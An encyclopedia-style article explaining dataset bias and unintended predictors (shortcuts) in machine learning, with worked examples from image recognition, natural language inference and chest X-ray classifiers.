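# Dataset bias in machine learning: how unrepresentative training data creates unintended predictors of labels

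## What dataset bias means

In machine learning, dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it is meant to represent. A machine learning program works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so it easily picks up the peculiarities of those examples. If nearly every cow in a photo collection stands in a green field, the color green predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does, and a program trained on those photos may rely on the grass. It will then do badly at recognizing a cow on a beach.

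Much of the standard vocabulary comes from computer vision, the study of how programs can recognise what an image shows. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared the image collections then in wide use and named four kinds of bias in them. The problem extends beyond everyday photographs, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists studies of dataset bias in brain scans, licence-plate pictures and text.

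### Training data and data in use

A program that sorts photographs into "cow" and "no cow" learns from examples. Each example pairs an input x, the pixel values of one photograph, with a label y, the answer that some person or procedure recorded for it. The program is a classifier, a function f that takes an input and returns a label. To train it, developers choose a loss function ℓ(f(x), y), which measures how wrong each answer is. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A computer then adjusts the internal settings of f, of which a modern neural network has millions or more, to minimize the average loss over the n training examples.

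A low average on the training examples proves little, because f may have memorised them. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual precaution, which is to split the collection into training data, validation data for choosing between versions of the model, and a held-out test set that developers leave alone until the model is finished. The test set guards against memorising, but it comes from the same collection as the training data, so if every cow in the collection is in a field, every cow in the test set is too.

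Two probability distributions make the difficulty exact. The training distribution P is the one from which the training examples and their labels in effect come. The deployment distribution Q is the distribution of the inputs and correct labels that the classifier meets in use. The expected loss of f, its average loss over endlessly many fresh examples, has a value under each:

L(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) ~ P

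L(f; Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) ~ Q

Training reduces an estimate of L(f; P), and the held-out test set gives a fresh estimate of the same quantity. The loss users experience is L(f; Q). The test score is a fair forecast of that loss when P and Q are equal, because the two losses are then the same for every f. Otherwise the losses can differ, and the test score alone can't reveal the difference.

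Any difference between P and Q counts as distribution shift. Dataset bias is narrower. It is a systematic difference between a dataset and the particular Q it is supposed to represent, so a statement about bias is incomplete unless it specifies Q. Suresh and Guttag use Boston as an example. Data that represents Boston may misrepresent Indianapolis, and Boston data from thirty years ago may misrepresent Boston today.

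Torralba and Efros make the same point about pictures. They argue that an unbiased representation of the visual world makes little sense without a specified observer and task, since a wandering bird sees a different world from a wandering human. For object recognition, they choose the task that most datasets shared at the time, detecting common objects in the surroundings people typically encounter. *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, by Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, builds on that choice by treating every image dataset as a biased sample of one common "visual world".

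Even when Q is named, nobody can measure the bias directly. Comparing a dataset with the visual world would require a second dataset to represent that world, and the second dataset might be biased too. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which deals with safety-critical software, similarly concludes that no one can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs, such as a drop in accuracy when a classifier trained on one dataset is tested on another, or how easily a program can tell which dataset a picture came from.

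### Selection, capture, labels and negatives

Selection bias arises when the collection procedure favours some kinds of input over others. For example, Torralba and Efros note that keyword searches on the internet return only particular types of picture. Datasets can also overrepresent some regions. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) cites several studies that find a disproportionate share of North American and European material in both ImageNet and LAION-5B, a later, web-scale set of captioned images. Medical datasets can overrepresent some groups of patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares public collections of chest X-rays and finds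 that most patients in PadChest are over 65, while patients between 40 and 65 dominate two others.

Capture bias comes from the way people take pictures, such as putting the object in the middle of the frame. Torralba and Efros also noticed that almost all the mugs returned by a Google image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. A classifier could do very well on such pictures even if its training data included no left-facing handles. Since the search engine chose those pictures and photographers composed them, the example shows that one dataset can have both selection and capture bias.

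Category or label bias concerns the labels, y. Many everyday categories have no sharp boundaries, so one annotator writes "grass" where another writes "lawn", or "painting" where another writes "picture". Two datasets can therefore contain the same images with different labels. The problem is worse when the recorded label is a proxy for what the model is meant to predict. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who improves a smile detector that works badly on women by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague, who uses human ratings to train a program to pick job candidates, also collects more data on women but sees no improvement, because the raters had marked women down and further ratings from the same source repeat the error.

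Negative set bias is the least familiar of the four. A dataset for recognising cars needs pictures of cars, the positives, and pictures of other things, the negatives. The negatives represent what Torralba and Efros call "the rest of the world", but they are only a small sample of it. A detector trained to distinguish cars only from trees and houses may well mistake a bus for a car.

To see how much this matters, they trained a detector on each of six datasets, using 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and tested each detector twice. Both tests used positives from the detector's own dataset. The negatives came from that dataset in one test and from all six datasets pooled in the other. Both tests used the same number of negatives, so that guessing would score equally in each. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector ranks the true objects above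 everything else.

| Dataset | Car, own negatives | Car, pooled negatives | Person, own negatives | Person, pooled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

On SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL the score fell by 15 to 22% of its original value. The detectors, cars and people were the same as before, so the loss came entirely from unfamiliar negatives that looked too much like positives. ImageNet's score did not fall, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of its own negatives. They also count Caltech101 and MSRC as unaffected, despite MSRC's loss of 6 to 7%, and suspect that these two datasets were too easy. The pooled set is a rough substitute for the rest of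 the world, since it lacks whatever all six datasets leave out.

The detectors of 2011 used hand-designed features. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) checked whether the problem persisted with features taken from a neural network. They trained cow classifiers on one dataset, tested them on others, and then repeated the test with negatives from the classifier's home dataset. This change removed nearly half of the relative loss in performance for two of the four datasets and very little for a third. For the fourth, the loss grew slightly. The study used few cow pictures (30 for training, 18 for testing), but the result suggests that the choice of negatives still matters with better features.

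Tommasi and colleagues also connect the kinds of bias to the two parts of the joint distribution P(x, y), which is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), how probable each label is for a given input. Capture bias mainly alters P(x), while they trace category bias and negative set bias to differences in P(y | x).

### Other things called bias or error

"Bias" has so many uses that papers on dataset bias often distinguish them, and random sampling error is the easiest to confuse with it. Suppose 30% of the photographs in Q show night scenes. A random sample of 100 will typically miss that share by four or five percentage points in either direction, and a random sample of 10,000 by about half a point. But if the photographers worked only by day, the share of night scenes is zero however many pictures they take. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics,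 Politics, and Machine Learning*, note that random samples are accurate only on average, so a single draw can be badly skewed by luck, and that no sample can match the population on every variable at once. Dataset bias is therefore better understood as a property of the collection procedure, and so of P, than as any mismatch found in one sample.

Label noise means scattered mistakes in the labels, such as slips of the mouse. A constant rate of random slips also makes the labels under P differ from the correct ones under Q, but with two labels and an error rate below one half, the most probable label for each picture is still the right one, and more data reduces the effect of the errors. More data does not help if annotators consistently call wolves "dogs". *ECCV Caption* (2022), a study of errors in a set of captioned images, reserves "bias" for a discrepancy between what the whole annotation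 process produces and the true labels. Its example is a process in which a model preselects the labels that human annotators see.

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the gap between its average value over many samples and the true quantity. An estimator can be biased even when the data are representative. On random samples, for example, the variance formula that divides by n gives, on average, (n − 1)/n times the true variance. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses "estimator bias" more loosely, for the gap in a single sample, as when the people in a survey average 210 cm in height and the population averages 170 cm. Dataset bias can produce estimator bias in the textbook sense. For a fixed classifier f, the average loss on examples from P is an unbiased estimate of L(f; P), but it is a biased estimate of L(f; Q) whenever the two expected losses differ.

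Most readers will know bias from the news as social bias: unequal treatment of groups of people, or stereotypes about them. Some researchers use "dataset bias" in this sense. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), for instance, divides it into the under-representation of demographic groups, the association of groups with stereotyped attributes, and effects specific to combinations such as race with gender. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) distinguish social bias from unrepresentativeness with the example of an indoor furniture dataset, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. A representative dataset can also contain social bias. In 2018 women held 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, and a faithful sample of those executives would reproduce that imbalance. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and point out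 that it survives perfect sampling. The two ideas overlap when the way data is collected leaves people out, as with the face datasets that Stinson discusses, in which white men are far more common than in the populations where the software is used.

### An unrepresentative sample that does no harm

A model can predict well even when its training data is highly unrepresentative of the data it is used on. Suppose y depends on x along a straight line, apart from random noise, and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 while all the inputs in use lie between 2 and 3. A straight line fitted to enough of the training points will closely match the true line and predict well at 3.

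*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. It assumes that the distribution of inputs differs between training and use but the relation between input and label does not, and that the family of models contains the true relation. Under these assumptions, ordinary training on data from P brings the expected loss under Q close to the best possible value. The excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The mismatch still matters because the excess also depends on how much information the training inputs give about the parts of the relation that matter in use. A less informative sample must therefore be larger to reach the same loss.

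The guarantee no longer holds when the family of models doesn't contain the true relation. For example, if the true relation is y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best straight-line fit is y = x − 1/6. Its error is at most 1/6 in that range, but at x = 3 it predicts about 2.8, while the true value is 9. Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to approximate the true relation, and they may be right. But their main bound also assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, and a deep network usually has many settings that fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on other inputs.

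Whether the harmless sample is biased depends on whether the definition of bias counts only relevant differences. In *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, a paper on medical studies, Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) hold that a sample represents a population only with respect to a particular causal effect. The sample and the population must have the same causal structure and the same distribution of the other factors that could distort the effect, but they may differ in everything else. This definition suits drug trials, because doctors know a good deal about what influences the outcome. It is harder to apply to image classifiers, because one would have to know which properties of a picture affect the classifier before one could say whether the dataset is biased, and those properties are usually in doubt. It is simpler to call the sample biased, since P differs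 systematically from Q, and to treat harm as a separate question whose answer depends on the model and the task.

Separating the two questions also lets us account for bias that people introduce on purpose. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, find two competing ideals in the literature. One is a sample that is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. The other is a sample that covers the whole range of inputs, whatever the proportions. A group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a miniature, which may be too few examples for the model to serve that group well, as Suresh and Guttag observe. Adding examples from that group moves P away from Q but can improve the classifier.

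### A representative sample in which the background predicts the label

Torralba and Efros ask how a boat classifier could learn to attend to the boat instead of the water beneath it when the pictures always show boats on water. Suppose that boats are also nearly always on water in the photographs the classifier is used on, and that the dataset is a large random sample of such photographs. Water then predicts "boat" equally well in the training data and under Q.

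If bias is a difference between a dataset and its Q, a correlation is a bias only if it is stronger, weaker or absent in use. The water behind the boats reflects how people photograph boats, and a dataset without it would misrepresent those photographs. Many researchers would still call this dataset biased. *ConceptScope* (2025), a method for finding such correlations automatically, lists among "dataset biases" both the backgrounds in Waterbirds, a test set that pairs kinds of bird with land or water scenery, and objects that tend to appear together in ImageNet.

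The classifier may still rely on the water. Its held-out score will accurately predict its performance in use as long as Q stays the same, and it will miss the occasional boat on a trailer at about the same rate in the test and in use. As a remedy, Torralba and Efros propose a large set of negatives that show rivers, lakes and sea without boats. If such scenes are common in use but missing from the dataset, adding them corrects a negative set bias. If they are rare in use, adding them makes the dataset less representative, but it is still the obvious way to get a classifier that relies on the boat itself.

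## Unintended predictors of labels

An unintended predictor of a label is a property of the input that predicts the label under the training distribution P and that the trained model uses, although its designers did not mean it to. The green field behind the cows is one if the classifier relies on it. Researchers also call such properties "shortcuts" or "spurious features". Some call models that rely on them "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that audiences around 1900 believed could count but that was responding to its questioners' posture.

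### Why the definition needs three conditions

A property can influence a model without predicting the label under P. Suppose one cow photograph in the training set has a scratch in the corner, and the model uses the scratch to memorise that photograph's label. Scratches are not associated with cows in new photographs from P, so the scratch does not help the model on a held-out test set. This is ordinary overfitting, which the test reveals. An unintended predictor still predicts labels in the test set, so it can go unnoticed for years.

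The requirement that the model use the property matters because a dataset can contain a cue that a given model ignores. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which networks were given only a blank-looking 20-by-20-pixel patch of background from each picture. On one face dataset, a network trained on the patches identified the right person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% by chance. On a set of endoscopy pictures, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by chance. The background therefore predicts the label in both datasets, but a network given the whole picture might not rely on it.

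Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found two classifiers that differed in this way. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About 20% of its horse pictures carried a photographer's copyright tag near the bottom edge, which nobody noticed when setting up the benchmark. One classifier used Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of hand-designed local features, and the other was a neural network. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.45 and 81.60 respectively.

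Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each classification showed that the Fisher vector classifier focused on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, this classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as "horse". Removing the tag left the network's output almost unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because the network had trained on the 2012 edition of the benchmark, and the edits concern individual pictures rather than the whole test set. Still, they show that classifiers with equal scores can rely on different rules. The network also had an unintended predictor. It required square inputs, so the developers padded the pictures by repeating their border pixels, and the network used the resulting plain blue strips around aeroplanes as evidence for "aeroplane".

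Without the condition about the designers, the definition would take in every feature that a good classifier uses, including the outline of the horse.

### Rules that pass the held-out test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the best-known general account of unintended predictors. It starts with all possible decision rules, meaning all ways of assigning an answer to every input, and narrows them down in steps. It illustrates this with pictures that each show a star or a moon.

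Most possible rules for telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons are useless. For example, one rule labels a picture "star" whenever it contains a white pixel, although pictures of moons contain white pixels too. A much smaller set of rules labels the training pictures correctly, some only by memorising them. Fewer rules also label held-out pictures correctly. Some of these, including the intended solution, keep working when the data changes systematically. The others are shortcuts.

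In the example, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. At least three features were therefore enough to pass the held-out test: shape, number of white pixels, and position. A simple three-layer network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons appeared in other places. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have learned to use position, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The rule a network learns thus depends on the model as well as the data. A later section discusses why training settles on one rule rather than another.

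Geirhos and colleagues require a shortcut to fail on some shifted data, whereas a predictor can meet the three conditions for being unintended without failing on any data. They also don't specify which shifts count. For example, a rule that counts white pixels still works when an object's position changes but fails when its size changes.

### Causes, effects and accidents of collection

Unintended predictors can be related to the label in different ways, and the relation affects how long they stay useful. A program for detecting a lung disease in chest X-rays, for example, might use several kinds of unintended predictors.

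A patient's sex may affect the chance of having the disease, and a network can often tell the sex from a chest image. Sex is then a cause of the label, or stands in for one. The ward is more like an effect of the disease. Doctors send sicker patients to particular wards, where staff may use portable machines, so any trace of the machine in the image becomes evidence of illness. Other features predict the label only because of how someone gathered the data. If the images of sick patients come from one archive and those of healthy patients from another, the lettering each archive uses will predict the disease perfectly.

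A cause of the disease keeps predicting it wherever the cause acts in the same way. The ward keeps predicting it as long as hospitals keep their routines, but the lettering stops predicting it as soon as the pictures come from somewhere else. These are only tendencies. For example, a vaccination campaign aimed at men could break the link between sex and the disease. Whether a feature is a cause also doesn't determine whether the designers intended the program to use it. The shadow on the lung that a radiologist looks for is an effect of the disease, while sex can be a cause that the designers wanted the program to ignore.

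### Animals at new camera sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) made the cow on the beach a standard example of dataset bias. The researchers gave three pictures of cows to a commercial tagging program. It ranked "cow" first for a cow in a pasture, but left the word out of its top five tags for two pictures of cows by the sea. These pictures only illustrate the problem, which the paper measures using other animals.

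Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Because no photographer chooses the moment or the framing, much of the capture bias described earlier is absent. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine sites not used in training. With empty frames left out, the network classified each picture as one of 15 kinds of animal. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones.

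The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in the mix probably doesn't explain the gap. But each site had its own mix, so the network could use a background that identifies the site to predict which animal is likely to be there.

How much the classifier relied on the background is less certain. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background. Error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The rate was 2.4 times as high at new sites, slightly more than the 2.2 times found with full pictures. If the background were the whole cause, cropping should have lowered that ratio. New sites also differ in cameras, lighting and viewing angles. The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier depends on the site, but weaker evidence that the background is the reason.

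### Sentences that give away their labels

Natural language inference is the task of classifying a sentence, the hypothesis, as definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction) given another sentence, the premise. To build two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

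In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier without giving it the premise. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one of them should do little better than always choosing the most common label.

| Test set | Commonest label | Hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|
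| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The workers had used shortcuts. To write a contradiction, they often added a negative word such as "no", "never" or "nobody". For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample entailment changed dogs in a field to animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words that best predict entailment in SNLI.

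The causal direction is unusual here because the worker received the label first and then wrote a sentence to fit it. The negation is therefore an effect of the label, but only in datasets made this way. Each example is correct on its own, and the fault, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, lies in the distribution of the sample. The pattern extends beyond these two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), an earlier study found that classifiers given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

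These results don't show whether models given both sentences use the cue, so Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those their word-counting classifier got right and those it got wrong. In SNLI, the best of three such models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on the cues. The drop is consistent with this, but examples without an obvious cue may also be harder in other ways.

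Evidence on later models is mixed. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premise from MultiNLI examples and found that three newer language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored between 35.2% and 35.8%, no better than always guessing the most common label. An older recurrent network scored 45.2%. The newer models may have ignored the cue, or they may have scored poorly because inputs without a premise were unfamiliar, in which case they could still rely on "never" when both sentences are present. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, still use the link between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI as a standard test case, with BERT as the model.

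### Hospitals in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random chest X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it come from the NIH. A rule that looks only at the hospital, and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, is right for 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73 of the pairs and wrong for about 0.02. The remaining 0.25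 are ties, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

A network could easily learn that rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source of a picture, and it recognised over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai pictures. Their pneumonia network, trained on both sources, scored 0.931 on held-out pictures from the two combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on the NIH pictures alone. The combined score is so much higher because many of the pairs used to calculate it contain one picture from each source, where recognising the hospital helps. At Indiana the same network scored 0.815, well below 0.931 but no worse than within either training hospital. This suggests that it lost the benefit of the hospital cue rather than any skill at detecting pneumonia. The Indiana score is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885)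 because the set had only 39 pictures with pneumonia.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues controlled the pneumonia rates. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two larger sources and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well at Indiana as on the pooled test. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on the pooled test but not at Indiana.

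COVID-19 detectors showed a more extreme version of this problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noted that many published detectors had been trained on positive X-rays from one archive and negative X-rays from another. They built a similar dataset from 408 positive X-rays, gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out X-rays from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Swapping the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Networks trained on the Valencia X-rays did poorly on the first dataset, even though their training data came from a single region.

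DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Their evidence is stronger for the side markers than for the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The side markers are plainly irrelevant to disease, and the swap shows that the networks used them. The heatmaps also highlighted the diaphragm and heart outline, which they treat as suspect because radiologists do not routinely examine them for COVID-19. However, the disease could leave traces there that radiologists have not learned to look for.

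The models in both studies are now outdated, but work on chest X-ray data still has to deal with the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* screened four COVID-19 collections with classifiers that were each designed to detect a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. Both cues separated sick from healthy patients in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did so in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names unintended predictors as a major reason why reviewers found hardly any clinically usable models a year into the pandemic, and proposes automatic checks on the data before training. The 2025 comparison of public collections mentioned earlier found large differences in patients' ages, so pooling archives can still make age a clue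 to the source. In 2026 Gourabathina and colleagues included a large chest X-ray collection among their test cases and stressed that hospitals often don't know in advance which patients a model will fail. This work examines datasets and training methods, so it doesn't show how often products now in clinical use recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

### Intentions and tests

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the pictures of stars and moons makes shape the right feature to use and position the wrong one. A critic can therefore fairly say that "unintended" refers to what people wanted rather than to anything in the data, and that a network that classified by position did what its training rewarded.

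That is true of the training data, but designers can also state the deployment distribution Q. If they say that stars and moons will turn up anywhere in the frame, anyone can measure the position rule's accuracy under Q, whatever they think of the designers' wishes. The result depends on which Q they state. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) studied networks that relied on narrow frequency patterns, most of which corresponded to surface textures. These networks could still score well on shifted test sets that kept the textures, but the reliance hurt their performance on sketches, cartoons and paintings.

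The reply makes failure testable, but what counts as intended still depends on the designers' choice of Q. This weakness is limited if they write Q down before the test, because they then cannot adjust it to fit the result. A more practical problem is that the new data may contain the same cue as the old data. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over between their two datasets, so part of the performance that remained on the Valencia data may have come from posture. Researchers can also check whether a model uses a property without any distribution shift, by editing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag.

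### Huskies that always appear in snow

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that a classifier which tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture will certainly fail in the real world, because both animals also live where there is no snow. That reason would not apply to a program that counts huskies at a polar station, if the station's camera only ever photographs them in snow and also supplied the training pictures. But if the program relied on the snow, it would still be using an unintended predictor, because its designers want it to recognise the dogs.

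If every picture from the camera shows snow, snow does not help predict the label, so it is not an unintended predictor. Suppose instead that the huskies are out only in winter and other dogs pass the camera only in summer. Snow then predicts "husky" equally well under P and Q, and the program uses it although the designers did not mean it to, so all three conditions hold. As with the boats on water, the held-out score is a fair forecast of performance under this Q, so a test under it will find no failure.

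To be consistent, we should call snow an unintended predictor, though a harmless one at this station. If the designers learned of the rule and decided that it suited them, snow would stop being unintended without any change to the program or its accuracy, because whether a predictor is unintended depends partly on the designers.

The program in this example works only if snow and huskies always appear together at the station. That depends on the dogs, the weather and the people who run the station, and the pictures collected so far can't guarantee it. The program will count a wolf that wanders past in January as a husky. If the station keeps its huskies through the summer, the program will miss them on bare ground, even though its held-out score was excellent.

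## Why a mismatch between training and use lowers accuracy

When the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q differ, accuracy in use may drop slightly, collapse or even rise, depending on what has changed between P and Q and which features the classifier relies on.

### Types of shift

Besides the earlier split into P(x) and P(y | x), the joint distribution has a second one that starts from the label:

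P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The usual names for shifts refer to the factor that changes.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each input occurs | P(y \| x) | More pictures taken at night |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each label is | P(x \| y) | More camels, which look as they did before |
| Change in the relation between input and label | P(y \| x), how probable each label is for a given input | Often P(x), but not necessarily | A sandy background used to suggest a camel and now suggests a cow |

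Real shifts often mix these types, and the terminology varies. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where new inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, from correlation shift, where a spurious correlation weakens or reverses. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input into a part whose distribution for each label stays the same and a spurious part whose distribution for each label changes. In animal pictures, these could be the animal's shape and the background.

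### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with cows photographed on pasture and camels photographed on desert sand. Invented numbers show how the errors arise. Suppose half the pictures show cows and half show camels, and a classifier can use two cues, shape and background. Shape indicates the right animal 90% of the time, both in training and in use. Background indicates the right animal 95% of the time in training. For a given animal, the two cues are right or wrong independently of each other.

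A cue that is right with probability p shifts the log-odds of the label by ln(p / (1 − p)), which is ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20 for shape and ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94 for background. Because the cues are independent given the label, their log-odds add up. When both point to "cow", the total is 5.14, or a probability of 99.4%. When they disagree, the log-odds favor the label suggested by the background by about 0.7, which gives that label a probability of 68%.

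The best classifier under P therefore always gives the more likely answer given the background. Shape affects how confident it should be but never changes the answer. More training pictures from P would not help, because this rule is already the best one under P.

| Background in use | Accuracy of the background rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, as in training | 95% | 90% |
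| Right 50% of the time (uninformative) | 50% | 90% |
| Right 5% of the time (reversed) | 5% | 90% |

A developer who compares the two rules on held-out pictures will choose the background rule. That rule is the better choice as long as it is right more than 90% of the time in use, so a small shift between training and use does not change which rule is better.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simulation with shape and colour. When colour agreed with the label in 98% of the training examples, a classifier trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99% accuracy on them. Its accuracy fell to 14% when the researchers reversed the correlation, while a classifier that used only shape stayed near 85%. A rule based on colour alone would have scored 2% after the reversal, so the first classifier must have relied partly on shape.

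### Which shift turns the background into errors

Label shift alone does not lower accuracy in the cow and camel example. If 90% of the pictures in use show cows, but each animal still appears on its usual background 95% of the time, the background rule is still right 95% of the time. Label shift does change the accuracy of a classifier that recognises one animal better than the other, whatever features it uses.

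Covariate shift can lower accuracy without making the background rule a bad choice. In training, shape and background disagree in 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14% of the pictures. Suppose they disagree in 86% of the pictures encountered in use, while each combination of shape and background keeps the same label probabilities. The background rule then scores 0.14 × 99.4% + 0.86 × 67.9% ≈ 72%. That is 23 points lower than before because pictures with conflicting cues are harder to classify, but no other rule based on these two cues would do better.

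When the background correlation reverses, the cues again disagree in 86% of the pictures, and every combination of shape and background is as common as in the covariate shift just described. But the label probabilities for each combination have changed, so a cow shape on sand now almost always means a cow. The background rule scores 5%, while the shape rule still scores 90%. An unintended predictor therefore produces avoidable errors when its relation to the label changes. Someone who has only unlabelled pictures from use, and can see only these two cues, cannot tell whether the background rule scores 72% or 5%.

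The type of shift also depends on how one describes the input. If x is the whole picture, and a careful person can always tell which animal it shows, then a cow on a beach is still a cow, so P(y | x) never changes and the reversal is a covariate shift. The reversal changes only the relation between the label and the two cues that the classifier extracts from the picture. The guarantee of Ge and colleagues for covariate shift is of little use here, because a classifier that has discarded the details that would identify the cow cannot represent the true relation.

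### Worst-group accuracy and the Waterbirds benchmark

Average accuracy can hide these errors, so researchers divide the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and unintended predictor, and measure accuracy in each. The lowest result is called the worst-group accuracy.

| Group | Share of training pictures | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
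| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |

The background rule has an average accuracy of 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. The two small groups contain the bias-conflicting examples, in which the unintended predictor predicts the wrong label. If the proportions of the groups change between training and use but the pictures within each group stay the same, the new accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy for any mix of the groups.

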